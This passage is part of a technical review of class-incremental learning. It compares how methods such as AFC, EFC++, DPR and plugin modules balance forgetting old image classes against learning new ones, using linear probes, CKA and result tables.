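where K′ and L′ are the centred tables and the sums run over all pairs of images. The result ranges from 0 for unrelated tables to 1 for proportional ones. Reordering the features does not change it, and the two networks may have different numbers of features.

CKA can stay high even when a network learns a useful new feature, as the wolf and fox example shows. Suppose the old network gives a wolf and a fox the features (2, 0) and a bicycle (−2, 0), and the new network moves the fox to (2, 3). Foxes and wolves are now separable, but CKA is still 0.90 over the three images and exactly 1 over the wolf and the bicycle alone.

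Kim and Han computed CKA only on validation images from the first 500 classes. A high value therefore shows that the features of old classes changed little, but it gives little information about how the network represents new ones.

Kim and Han compared the first and last extractors at 50 points in the network. Fine-tuning changed mainly the later layers, and this observation led to partial-DER. The constrained methods kept the layers more similar, to varying degrees. AFC's similarity was high throughout, while PODNet's and AANet's was high in most layers but dropped sharply in a few. AANet's four drops were exactly twelve layers apart. Kim and Han suspect that its stable and plastic branches diverge within each stage of the network until the next fusion brings them together.

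For new classes, the study used t-SNE, which plots long feature vectors as points in a plane while keeping similar vectors close together. It plotted 100 images from the last group of classes, once with features from the first extractor and once with features from the last. The two sets of points lay in different regions for fine-tuning and joint training, but mostly overlapped for AFC, AANet, PODNet and LUCIR. A hundred images is a small sample, but the plots agree with the probe results.

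Low CKA similarity does not prove forgetting, however. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. They compared their first-task probe results with CKA values from an earlier study of the same setup. In the second-to-last block, CKA was 0.31, but probe accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. In the last block, CKA was 0.22 and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. In two early blocks, first-task accuracy rose slightly. CKA cannot distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, so probe accuracy is better evidence of whether a network learned.

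### A frozen network near the top of the ranking

Exploit takes this finding to its extreme by keeping the network completely frozen after the first stage. In each later step, Kim and Han trained only the weight vectors of the 100 new classes, using a loss that compared those classes with one another and ignored the old ones. At the end they joined all the weight vectors into one classifier. This needed no stored images and about 10 passes over each step's data, compared with 90 to 120 for the other methods.

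Exploit finished at 60.5%, ahead of every method in the table except DER and joint training. SS-IL used a different class order, so its score is not strictly comparable. Exploit and AFC had the same probe accuracy, 62.9%, so Exploit's 1.5-point lead over AFC came entirely from the last layer. The five methods whose probe accuracy barely changed after the first stage differ by only 0.9 points in final probe accuracy but by almost 19 points in the accuracy of their own classifiers, so most of the apparent progress between them over the years, on this benchmark, came from better last layers.

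Average incremental accuracy, the usual summary score, makes this hard to notice because it includes early classes in more tests than late ones. In this protocol, the first 500 classes make up 100% of the first test, 83% of the second and 50% of the last, which gives them 70% of the overall weight. The last 100 classes appear in only one of the six tests and have a weight of 1.7%. A network that recognised 70% of images from the first 500 classes at every stage and no images from later classes would average 49%, compared with 41.4% for fine-tuning and 31.5% for iCaRL.

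*Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2024) derives the same weakness for protocols in which later classes have only a few images each. The larger the first task is relative to the others, the more its classes dominate the score. *Toward industrial use of continual learning* (2024) makes a separate objection, that averaging over classes hides differences in accuracy between them. In its CIFAR experiments, accuracy varied widely between classes during training even for methods with high average scores, including DER.

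Frozen networks have remained competitive in average accuracy. *CIFNet* (2025) compared three methods that freeze their feature extractors with methods that keep adapting theirs, some of them pretrained. Two of the frozen methods had the highest average accuracy on ImageNet-100, while TagFex, which adapts its extractor, had the highest on CIFAR-100.

Kim and Han argue that a frozen network is not a good enough solution, even though it scores this well. With a classifier trained on all the data, the static features still reach only about 63%, seven to eight points below the jointly trained network, so further improvements to the last layer cannot close the gap.

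### Do the results hold in other settings?

Starting with 500 classes favours static methods, so Kim and Han also tested AFC and DER on ten equal tasks of 100 classes. AFC's probe accuracy rose from 42.1% to 48.8%, while DER's rose from about 35% to 64.8% and joint training's from about 35% to 70.8%. AFC did learn something, but its gain of 6.7 points was less than a fifth of joint training's. Judging by how closely DER followed joint training, AFC's final features were only a little better than DER's after two or three tasks.

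The check also shows a weakness in the comparison. No method applies its constraint during the first task, so the first extractors should be about equally good, but AFC started about seven points ahead. Kim and Han trained some models with official code, took others from a third group's code, and received SS-IL's from its developers, so learning rates, training lengths and classifier types differed. In the 500-class experiment, the first-stage probes ranged from 60.0% to 62.9%, a wider spread than the change in any of the five static methods. These differences don't explain why the five methods barely changed, because each change is measured from the method's own starting point, but they make it unwise to rank the methods by changes of a point or less.

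Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2022) ran the closest parallel experiment, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning*. The methods they tested also replay stored images. BiC combines logit distillation with a correction for the bias towards recent classes. The table shows probe accuracy on all 100 classes after the first and last tasks. Its last column shows the final accuracy of each network's own classifier.

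| | Probe, 50 classes then 5 at a time | Probe, ten tasks of 10 | Own classifier, ten tasks of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 61.2 → 56.1 | 33.1 → 56.1 | 37.2 |
| MAS | 60.6 → 61.1 | 32.7 → 58.9 | 36.5 |
| BiC | 61.7 → 60.6 | 27.2 → 61.6 | 44.6 |
| PODNet | 63.4 → 68.3 | 28.3 → 53.4 | 50.7 |
| SS-IL | 61.6 → 66.5 | 31.7 → 55.4 | 53.1 |
| AFC | 63.3 → 68.1 | 29.9 → 55.7 | 54.9 |
| Joint training | final 74.0 | final 74.3 | 75.6 |

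In the warm start, PODNet, SS-IL and AFC each gained about five points, so the complete lack of improvement that Kim and Han reported did not recur on the smaller dataset. One likely reason is that the first task had about 65,000 images instead of 650,000, which left more to learn. All three methods still ended about six to seven points below joint training.

The cold start is worse for PODNet, SS-IL and AFC. They had the highest accuracy with their own classifiers, but their features ended slightly worse than those of plain fine-tuning and six to eight points worse than BiC's. Cha and colleagues also compared each network's last layer with one retrained on all the data, leaving out PODNet and AFC because they don't use an ordinary linear classifier. SS-IL's last layer was closer to the retrained version than fine-tuning's or MAS's, which helps to explain how a network with weaker features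 can score higher. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with PODNet's features clearly the worst.

They also tested whether unequal starting points mattered by shortening the first task's training until all the first networks had about equal probe accuracy. In the warm start, this lowered PODNet's first probe from 63.4% to 61.3%. Its final accuracy dropped from 64.4% to 60.9%, so it fell behind SS-IL (61.7%). The weaker starting networks did not catch up later, as PODNet's probe gain shrank from 4.9 points to 2.0 and AFC's from 4.8 to 3.1. It therefore seems unlikely that methods in Kim and Han's experiment did not improve merely because they started from unusually good networks.

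DER's gain may also come partly from its wider final probe, which uses 3,072 features from six extractors, against 512 for the single networks. A wider probe can fit more even if the extra features add little, and Kim and Han did not control for this. In later experiments with a similar design, other researchers compressed the joined features back to their original number and still found a clear advantage over a single fine-tuned network, so width probably doesn't account for most of DER's gain.

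A more serious limit is that Kim and Han tested only methods published up to 2022, on one dataset and with one architecture. Their results cannot show that every constraint stops feature learning, and BiC, a constrained method in the table above, learned more than fine-tuning did.

### How much does fine-tuning forget?

Kim and Han's fine-tuned network lost 8.2 points, which looks like severe forgetting in the features. Davari and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%. When they trained a new classifier on the final features with the first task's images, accuracy on that task rose to 64.8%. Averaged over all tasks, the networks' own classifiers scored 35.5% for fine-tuning, 47.7% for Learning without Forgetting and 65.2% for replay with 20 images per class. Retrained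 classifiers scored 70.8%, 73.4% and 76.4%, so most of the apparent advantage of Learning without Forgetting and replay over fine-tuning was in the last layer.

Their experiments were task-incremental, so each classifier chose among only ten classes. Rigidity was clear when models learned ImageNet, then scenes, birds and flowers. EWC with a strong penalty preserved the ImageNet features best but scored 10 to 16 points below fine-tuning on the three new tasks.

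Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, tested a network's features by fine-tuning a copy of it on a held-out task with classes it had never trained on. Under plain sequential training, the features kept improving from task to task but fell further and further behind those from joint training. EWC and replay raised accuracy on old tasks considerably but hardly improved the features.

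To see why progress was slow, they built artificial tasks that alternated between two sets of underlying features. The network's weights moved towards the correct features when a task needed them and away when the next task did not. Similarity to the correct features levelled off at about 0.8. LUCIR and AANet showed much the same rise and fall in Kim and Han's per-group curves.

A good probe score on an old task does not prove that the network remembers it, because other tasks may have taught similar features. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore divide the loss in probe accuracy by what the network gained from training on the task:

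relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose probe accuracy on a task is 70% before the network trains on it, 85% just after and 71% a few tasks later. The network has lost 14 of the 15 points it gained from training on the task, or 93%, though a 14-point drop may look mild next to a collapse in its own classifier's accuracy.

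One study fine-tuned a network on 19 tasks of five classes each from a small version of ImageNet and compared it with copies that had each skipped one task. Just after training on a task, the network was 12 to 23 points better at it than the copy that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, so almost all of the network's remaining accuracy on the task could have come from training on the other tasks. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the probe measurement on CIFAR-100 and also found that accuracy on a task soon fell back to its level before training on that task.

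Hess and colleagues attribute the disagreement between Davari's group and Kim and Han partly to the starting point, because Kim and Han first trained their networks on half of the dataset. The figures from Cha and colleagues fit this explanation well. Fine-tuning ended at 56.1% in both settings, down from 61.2% in one and up from 33.1% in the other, so the same training looks like forgetting or learning depending on how good the first features were.

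Hess and colleagues also measured how several constraints affect new learning. The table shows probe accuracy on each task just after training on it, and the improvement on a held-out task from before any training to the end of the sequence. The method in the second row keeps a copy of the fine-tuned network after every task and joins the copies' features, so nothing is lost. PackNet reserves separate weights for each task.

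| | Accuracy just after learning (%) | Gain on the held-out task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Fine-tuning, all copies kept | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| MAS | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Logit distillation | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

MAS and PackNet scored about seven points lower than fine-tuning on each new task, while logit distillation scored less than one point lower and produced better general features. The differences between fine-tuning, replay and MAS on the held-out task are within the margin of error. The results support the argument that parameter penalties and reserved weights make models rigid, but they support it much less for logit distillation.

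Finer-scale work suggests that some features that seem lost are only rearranged. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a feature vector as a longer list of mostly inactive values, each tied to a recurring visual pattern. Many patterns from an old task seemed to disappear after later training, but a simple linear map from the new features to the old ones recovered a large share of them. With logit distillation on two tasks from a small ImageNet variant, almost none stayed lost. Recovery became harder as tasks accumulated. A linear probe can use these rearranged features, but the network's own outdated classifier cannot.

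### How much of the gap to joint training is rigidity?

Kim and Han attribute the gap of seven to eight points between static methods and joint training to a lack of plasticity, but some of it may have another cause. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 at random into four parts that each contained all the classes, and trained a network on the parts one after another, so no new classes arrived after the first part. To rule out forgetting, they saved a copy of the network after each part and trained a probe on the joined features of all the copies. Together, the copies still did worse than a network that could train on all the data so far at every stage.

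This difference has been called the co-observation effect. A network may find some features that are useful across the whole dataset only when it trains on the different parts together. Logit distillation matched but did not surpass the saved copies. On ImageNet-100, replay needed about 15% of the old data to match the copies, and with 30% it closed half of the remaining gap.

DER is close to this arrangement, since it keeps every old extractor and trains a new one mostly on new images, with about 1.5% of the old ones. It reached 66.9% in Kim and Han's probes, about four points above the static methods and four below joint training. If DER shows what sequential training can achieve, about half of the gap between the static methods and joint training comes from failing to learn features that sequential training can provide. The rest may come from never training on all the classes together,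 which loosening the constraints would not fix.

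## Which constraint costs new classes the most, and can the cost be cut?

Most of the comparisons so far are between whole methods, which differ in their classifiers, stored images and training schedules as well as their constraints. Magistri and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *EFC++*, trying four constraints in the same training procedure and tuning the strength of each.

The procedure stores no old images. In each task, a ResNet-18 first learns the new classes under the constraint, using a cross-entropy loss over the new classes only. The feature extractor then stays fixed while a classifier for all classes seen so far trains on the features of the new images and on pseudo-features drawn from a Gaussian around each old class's stored mean. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 from a cold start. Plasticity is the accuracy on each task just after learning it, and the Fisher penalty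 is EWC's.

| Constraint | Forgetting, 10 tasks | Plasticity, 10 tasks | Final accuracy, 10 tasks | Forgetting, 20 tasks | Plasticity, 20 tasks | Final accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 67.3 | 84.3 | 23.7 | 72.0 | 83.2 | 14.8 |
| Logit distillation | 34.9 | 70.7 | 39.3 | 41.1 | 65.4 | 26.4 |
| Feature distillation | 12.7 | 51.8 | 40.4 | 8.8 | 35.9 | 29.0 |
| Empirical Feature Matrix | 16.2 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 18.5 | 50.8 | 33.7 |

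With the Fisher penalty, the network learns each new task very well and then forgets most of it. A network trained with feature distillation forgets little, but it recognises only about half of the images of a new task even straight after training on them, and only 36% when the tasks are smaller and more numerous. This weakness barely shows in final accuracy. With ten tasks, logit and feature distillation end about one point apart, although their accuracy on new classes differs by 19 points.

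Feature distillation hurts new classes the most in this comparison. The method in the last row, which the next part explains, recovers 11 of the 19 lost points but increases forgetting by 3.6 points.

I would not conclude from the table that parameter penalties are harmless to new classes. Magistri and colleagues tried five strengths for the Fisher penalty, and the highest, 100,000, worked best. A stronger penalty might have reduced both forgetting and the learning of new classes. In the AdaCL experiments, tuning EWC task by task cut its accuracy on newly learned classes to 33%, making it as rigid as any method in this table. The 84.3% probably also overstates how well the network learns new classes under the Fisher penalty. When features drift far, the stored means of the old classes no longer mark where those classes lie, so the classifier is less likely to mistake a new class for an old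 one.

### Sparing the directions that old classes do not use

Feature distillation penalizes changes to the feature vector equally in every direction, although the old classifier depends on only some of them. The Empirical Feature Matrix (EFM) measures how much each direction matters to that classifier.

The network computes p(y), the probability of class y, from the scores w_y · f, where f is the feature vector and w_y the weight vector of class y. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the features is

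∂ log p(y) / ∂f = w_y − w̄, with w̄ = Σ_j p(j) w_j

For one image x, the matrix sums the outer products of these gradients, weighted by probability:

E(x) = Σ_y p(y) (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)ᵀ

The EFM, written E, is the average of E(x) over the images of the task just finished. It is a Fisher information matrix over features instead of weights, so it is small. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, which gives E about 262,000 entries. EFC++ can therefore use the whole matrix, without the diagonal approximation that EWC needs. Computing E takes one forward pass over the images.

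Suppose that later training moves an image's features by δ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and for a small δ the divergence between the new and the old predictions is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ E(x) δ

(Magistri and colleagues leave out the ½, which only rescales the loss.) The expression δᵀE(x)δ is the variance of the changes in the class scores, weighted by the class probabilities. If every score rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the predictions don't change.

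The loss adds a second term, called damping, that resists movement in every direction:

L = average over images of δᵀ(λE + ηI)δ

Damping is included because the approximation holds only for small δ. Without it, features could drift any distance along directions in which E is zero. Magistri and colleagues use λ = 10 and η = 0.1.

The wolf and fox example shows what the two terms do. The old weight vectors are (1, 0) for wolf and (−1, 0) for bicycle, and the features of both wolf and fox photographs start at (2, 0). The only non-zero entry in E is about 0.07, for the first coordinate, so the loss penalizes changes in that coordinate with a strength of 0.81 and changes in the second with a strength of 0.1. The table shows where the fox features end up when the fox weight vector is fixed at (0, 1) and the cross-entropy covers all three classes.

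| Constraint | Strength, first coordinate | Strength, second coordinate | Fox features after training | Fox score | Wolf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distillation | 1 | 1 | (1.64, 0.39) | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| Weaker feature distillation | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.84, 1.69) | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| EFM, η = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | (1.75, 2.10) | 2.10 | 1.75 |
| EFM, η = 1 | 1.71 | 1 | (1.78, 0.40) | 0.40 | 1.78 |

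Weakening feature distillation also lets the network classify the fox correctly, but the first coordinate, which both old classes depend on, then moves more than four times as far as it does with the EFM. If the features of wolf photographs drifted the same way, the network would soon confuse wolves with other classes.

In the last row, too much damping turns the EFM back into feature distillation, which gives the wrong answer again. To avoid this, λν must exceed η for every non-zero eigenvalue ν of E (the weight E gives to one of its principal directions). In the example, λν is 0.71, so the condition holds when η is 0.1 but not when it is 1. Magistri and colleagues found that their settings met the condition for nearly all the non-zero eigenvalues on CIFAR-100.

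The condition does not always hold. The entry of 0.07 comes from a network that gives a wolf photograph a probability of 98%. If the probability were 99.9%, the entry would be 0.004 and λν only 0.04, which is below the damping. EWC's importances have the same weakness, since they also shrink as the network becomes more confident.

Two further experiments support the derivation. Magistri and colleagues first added random noise to the features of a trained network. Noise along the directions with positive eigenvalues changed the class probabilities a great deal, while noise along the other directions did not change them. After three tasks, the matrix from the third task covered the directions that mattered for all three. In the second experiment, they tried 25 combinations of λ and η. Too little damping increased forgetting, and too much lowered accuracy on new tasks. The best settings varied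 somewhat with the protocol. For instance, η = 1 did slightly better with a warm start and 20 tasks, so a constraint closer to feature distillation did not hurt there.

The constraint accounts for only part of the score. EFC, the earlier version of the method, used the same EFM loss and reached 43.6% in ten tasks, compared with 47.5% for EFC++. EFC trained the feature extractor with the old classes' pseudo-features mixed in, so it also had to learn to separate new images from old classes. The extra loss this added pushed the features along the directions that the EFM protects, while the stored class means went out of date. EFC++ instead trains the classifier after the feature extractor. Accuracy on new tasks was comparable in the two versions, so the gain of almost four points came from forgetting less.

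### Weighting channels by their effect on the old loss

The EFM acts only on the final features. In *Class-Incremental Learning by Knowledge Distillation with Adaptive Feature Consolidation*, Kang, Park and Han (2022) had already proposed AFC, a selective constraint on the feature maps inside the network. AFC is one of the methods that Kim and Han probed.

The idea is to ask how much a change in one channel would raise the loss on old classes. If training changes a channel's map from Z to Z′, the first-order estimate of the increase is the inner product of the change with the gradient of the loss, ⟨∇L, Z′ − Z⟩. Computing this during training would require either storing a gradient for every old image or an extra backward pass through the old network. AFC replaces it with an upper bound, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

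average increase ≤ √( average ‖∇L‖² × average ‖Z′ − Z‖² )

The first average depends only on the old network, so AFC computes it once, at the end of each task, and stores it as one number per channel, the importance I. The loss for the next task is the sum of I‖Z′ − Z‖² over all channels.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with typical gradient sizes of 2 and 0.1. Their importances are 4 and 0.01, which AFC rescales to 1.995 and 0.005 so that the layer's average is 1. For the same penalty, the second channel can change 20 times as much as the first.

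The bound is loose in two ways. First, it measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a change that leaves the old loss untouched counts as much as the most harmful change of the same size. The EFM does distinguish directions. Second, the bound concerns old images, of which the learner has few, so Kang and colleagues compute the distance over old and new images together and prove that this still bounds the distance on old images, up to a factor. If a fifth of the training images are old, the factor is five. The proof assumes that the images of each class keep the same distribution over time.

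Using the new images helped when few old ones were stored. On CIFAR-100, with 50 initial classes and one class added at a time, it raised average incremental accuracy from 40.4% to 44.7% with five stored images per class. With 50 stored images per class, accuracy was 65.1% either way.

In the same protocol, with 20 images per class, AFC's learned importances gave 62.2%, while PODNet's sums over rows and columns, which use no importances, gave 57.6%. This gap of about 4.5 points is the safer estimate of what AFC adds to the best earlier constraint of this kind. Setting every importance to 1 gave 40.8%, no better than fine-tuning, but the resulting 21-point gap may not be due to selectivity alone. Douillard and colleagues measured the same 40.8% for comparing feature maps number by number, so the uniform row may come from their experiments and not from a run in which only the importances differed.

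None of these figures separates new classes from old ones. In the linear probes, AFC's features improved on ImageNet-100 but not on ImageNet-1K. Kang and colleagues found that the importances in the last block varied less on ImageNet-1K, which they attribute to a harder dataset needing more of the features. More even importances bring AFC closer to uniform feature distillation, which might partly explain the difference in probe results, though this is a guess.

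### A much closer race with well-tuned distillation

Better-tuned feature distillation might recover some of its seven-point deficit to the EFM in *EFC++*. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, November 2026) makes the comparison more directly. It proposes Decision-Preserving Regularization (DPR), which starts from what a classifier needs to keep its old decisions.

The decision between two old classes i and j depends only on the difference between their scores. If features move by δ, that difference changes by (w_i − w_j) · δ. DPR penalises the squares of these changes over all pairs of the K old classes, and the sum simplifies:

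(1/K) Σ_{i<j} ((w_i − w_j) · δ)² = ‖W_c δ‖²

Here W_c is the old classifier's weight matrix after subtracting the average weight vector from each row. The result is K times the variance of the score changes, with every old class counted equally. The EFM computes the same kind of variance but weights each class by its predicted probability, so the two methods protect nearly the same thing. DPR finds the directions from the old weights alone, without images.

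The penalty ‖W_c δ‖² still resists movement more strongly in directions where the classifier has large weights. DPR removes this difference with whitening, which keeps the directions and discards their sizes. The final loss resists movement with a strength of 0.5 in every direction the old classifier uses and 0.01 in all others. With these strengths, the fox in the example ends at about (1.92, 4.30), where it is clearly classified as a fox.

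After each task, DPR also estimates how the means and covariances of old classes have changed. It fits one linear map plus a shift from the old network's features of the new images to the new network's features of the same images, then applies this map to the stored statistics.

On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, Zhu and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time. The choice of directions turned out to matter and the whitening hardly at all:

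- Replacing the protected directions with the same number of random ones lowered final accuracy from 51.0% to 46.4%.
- Using the classifier's own weighting of the directions, without whitening, gave 51.0%, the same as with it.
- Leaving the stored statistics uncorrected lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

The comparison with feature distillation used Tiny-ImageNet, with its 64 by 64 pixel images split into ten tasks of 20 classes. Zhu and colleagues first matched the trace of the two constraints, which is the sum of their strengths over all directions. In the last task, DPR protects 179 of 512 directions at 0.5 and the rest at 0.01, so trace-matched distillation holds all 512 at about 0.18. They then tried a tenth, three tenths, three times and ten times the matched strength. The table shows accuracy among all seen classes, averaged over the second, fifth and tenth tasks. The figures for trace-matched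 distillation are calculated from the reported differences.

| | Old classes | New classes | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-matched feature distillation | 50.65 | 50.00 | 50.33 |
| Feature distillation at its best strength | | | 50.87 |
| DPR | 49.56 | 52.57 | 51.06 |

DPR gained 2.57 points on new classes and lost 1.09 on old ones. Its mean was only 0.19 points higher than that of feature distillation at its best strength. That gain is very small compared with the standard deviation of DPR's final accuracy on this benchmark, which is 0.9 points over five runs, though a comparison from the same starting network is less noisy than that.

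The mean also gives the 20 new classes as much weight as all the old ones together, although old classes make up 90% of the test by the tenth task. If the average differences held at that point, DPR's accuracy over all classes would be about 0.7 points lower than that of trace-matched distillation. DPR's gain would then depend on giving the newest classes extra weight.

When Zhu and colleagues kept the old classifier fixed and let the network choose only among old classes, DPR turned 4.0% of previously correct answers into errors, compared with 6.0% for trace-matched distillation. This seems to point the other way, but the test leaves out the new classes, which compete more strongly with the old ones when the network learns them better. The loss of 1.09 points on old classes includes that competition.

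Selectivity gained seven points in *EFC++* but only 0.19 here. The measures and datasets differ, but I think a more important reason is that each feature-distillation run in the newer study lasted a single task and started from a network that DPR had trained up to that point. Rigidity therefore could not build up over a sequence of tasks as it did in *EFC++*. Both runs here also corrected the stored statistics with the same map, which protects old classes by another means, so old classes depend less on the constraint. In both experiments, sparing unused directions helped new classes, but neither shows how much of the benefit would remain with good tuning over a full sequence.

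The same doubt applies to DPR's main results. DPR reached 40.4% on Tiny-ImageNet in the full ten-task sequence, five points above the strongest competitor, but this comparison is between whole methods, and the statistics correction may well contribute more to the lead than the constraint does.

### A second network, or a small addition

The methods above loosen the constraint, while another approach keeps it and gives the network a separate source of plasticity. In *Achieving a Better Stability-Plasticity Trade-off via Auxiliary Networks in Continual Learning*, Kim, Noci and colleagues (2023) train an auxiliary network on the new task only, with no constraint to preserve old classes. They then train the main network to stay close to both its previous version and the auxiliary network, and the relative strength of these two terms sets the balance between stability and plasticity. Each term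 can be a parameter penalty or a distillation loss, so the method can be combined with most of the constraints in this section.

Pulling the main network towards an auxiliary network may not differ from simply weakening the old constraint. In the one-weight example, the old task wants the weight at 0, the new task wants it at 1, and a penalty of 9 lets it move only 10% of the way. The auxiliary network ends at 1. Adding a pull of strength 4 towards it moves the main weight 36% of the way, but so does reducing the old penalty from 9 to 1.8, so in this simple case the second network adds nothing that tuning could not. Any real benefit has to come from information the labels lack, such as how similar the new classes are to one another, which the auxiliary network's graded outputs reflect. The method also requires training a second network for every task.

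Kim and Han's probes give some reason for caution, since AANet's features hardly improved in them even though it also has a plastic branch. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) compares its two-phase method with AANet and auxiliary networks as additions to iCaRL and LUCIR, and reports more consistent gains for the two-phase method. But it takes the auxiliary-network figures from the original publication, and it compares average incremental accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance on new classes.

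Plugin modules add plasticity after the main training. *Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Class-Incremental Learning via Lightweight Plugins* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits each task into two phases. It is a retitled version of the paper that describes distillation and new learning as conflicting objectives. In the first phase, the network trains as usual, with distillation and replay. In the second, the network is frozen while a small module attached to its last convolutional layer trains on the same data without any distillation loss. The design borrows from LoRA, which adapts large pretrained networks by training a small number of added weights. The module passes the layer's input through a convolution with very few output channels, then through a second one that restores the original number, and adds the result to the layer's output. For a layer with 512 input and 512 output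 channels and 3 by 3 filters, a module with 16 intermediate channels has about 82,000 weights, compared with 2.4 million for the layer.

Each task gets its own module. At test time the network computes one feature vector per module and joins them, as DER does with its extractors. But the modules share all the layers below them, so the extra computation was only about 4% after 20 tasks. A small gating network reduces the weight of modules that are unlikely to help, such as those from tasks 1 and 2 when a photograph shows a class from task 3, because they never trained on that class.

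The table shows final accuracy with 2,000 stored images. WA is a distillation method that rescales the classifier's weights for new classes to remove the bias towards them.

| Base method | CIFAR-100, ten tasks, alone | With plugins | ImageNet-100, 50 classes then 10 at a time, alone | With plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, no distillation | 39.3 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| iCaRL | 41.3 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
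| BiC | 42.6 | 43.7 | 49.8 | 57.2 |
| WA | 51.8 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 64.4 |

The plugins help, but probably mostly because they add parameters and features for each task, as any expansion method does. Plain replay, which has no distillation loss, gained 2.5 and 6.5 points from them, while the five distillation methods that Xu and colleagues tested gained 2.0 and 4.0 on average. The results are therefore weak evidence that distillation had been hindering adaptation. Xu and colleagues also ran every method with only one random seed, so gains of about a point are hard to interpret.

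Modules next to the classifier raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, while modules in the middle or first layers lowered it. Kim and Han's results with partial-DER are consistent with this. With equal total memory on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, WA reached 64.8% with plugins and 59.0% without them. DER and TagFex, both with WA's correction, reached 60.3% and 64.1%.

Another way to use this layered pattern is to classify from the layers that change least. Szatkowski, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary Classifiers Improve Stability and Efficiency in Continual Learning*, attached extra classifiers to early layers and found these could beat the final classifier on old tasks. This protects old classes without further constraining the later layers, which new classes need most.

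### What selectivity leaves unsolved

EFC++ finished at 47.5% accuracy with ten tasks and 33.7% with 20, while joint training on the same data reaches 71.0%. To measure how much of the gap came from outdated statistics, Magistri and colleagues passed the old images, which the method isn't normally allowed to use, through the current network and gave the classifier the true mean and covariance of every old class.

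| CIFAR-100, cold start | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored means, never updated | 46.3 | 31.7 |
| EFC++ (means updated, covariances fixed) | 47.5 | 33.7 |
| True means, covariances fixed | 49.2 | 37.0 |
| True means and covariances | 49.3 | 38.6 |
| Joint training | 71.0 | 71.0 |

Perfect statistics recovered less than two of the 23.5 missing points in the ten-task run, and about five of 25 on ImageNet-1K in ten tasks. Nearly all the rest must come from the features themselves or from modelling each class as a Gaussian. Some of it may come from the co-observation effect, which no constraint could remove.

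The number of directions that selective constraints can protect also grows with the number of classes. Magistri and colleagues found that the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the EFM equals the number of classes seen so far minus one. As with logit distillation, this is because E is built from differences between weight vectors. DPR protects at most the same number of directions. In the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, a network with 512 features has 90 old classes, so 89 directions are protected and 423 are nearly free. A shortage of free directions therefore cannot explain the gap to joint training on that dataset.

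With more classes, the free directions should run out, as they can under logit distillation. This is an inference from the formulas, and the experiments above do not test it in isolation. From the seventh task of 100 classes on ImageNet-1K, DPR would hold every direction with a strength of 0.5, which is plain feature distillation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the protected directions can fill the whole space and suggest dropping the less important ones when there are thousands of classes. The EFM should degrade more gradually because its eigenvalues remain unequal, so it would still resist change in some directions much less than in others. Even so, the network would learn the final tasks of a long sequence under the tightest constraint, when its features have the most classes to separate.

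## Does the size of the first task decide whether rigidity hurts?

In the cold-start experiments of EFC++, where the first task is small, feature distillation let the network recognise only about half of each new task. The same rigidity hurts much less after a large first task, for two reasons. A network that has learned to tell 50 classes apart has more of the features that later classes need than a network trained on ten. The first classes also count for more in the score, so a method that protects them does well even if it learns little afterwards.

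The effect on the score is purely arithmetic. The table shows what share of each measure comes from the first task's classes on CIFAR-100.

| Protocol | Share of final accuracy | Share of average incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 | 50% | 70% |
| Warm, 40 classes, then twenty tasks of 3 | 40% | 62% |
| Cold, ten tasks of 10 | 10% | 29% |
| Cold, twenty tasks of 5 | 5% | 18% |

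The average also includes a test taken before any incremental learning. Huang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning via Incremental Representation*, trained a ResNet-18 on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then on five tasks of ten. With nothing to prevent forgetting, its accuracy fell from 79.1% after the first task to about 11% after the last, but its average was 24.9%, more than half of which came from the first test. Adding plain feature distillation raised the final accuracy to 54.1%, so a strict constraint works well in this protocol. When they split the classes into four equal tasks instead, relatively weak distillation worked best.

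### How much is left to learn

Magistri and colleagues separately measured how the size of the first task affects features. They trained a ResNet-18 on 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained a linear probe on all 100. They call the gap between this probe and joint training the plasticity potential, because it is the most a network could gain by continuing to adapt. The gap was widest after 10 classes and much narrower after 50.

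In probes by Cha and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes, the fine-tuned network started 13 points below joint training after a first task of 50 classes, and 41 points below after a first task of ten.

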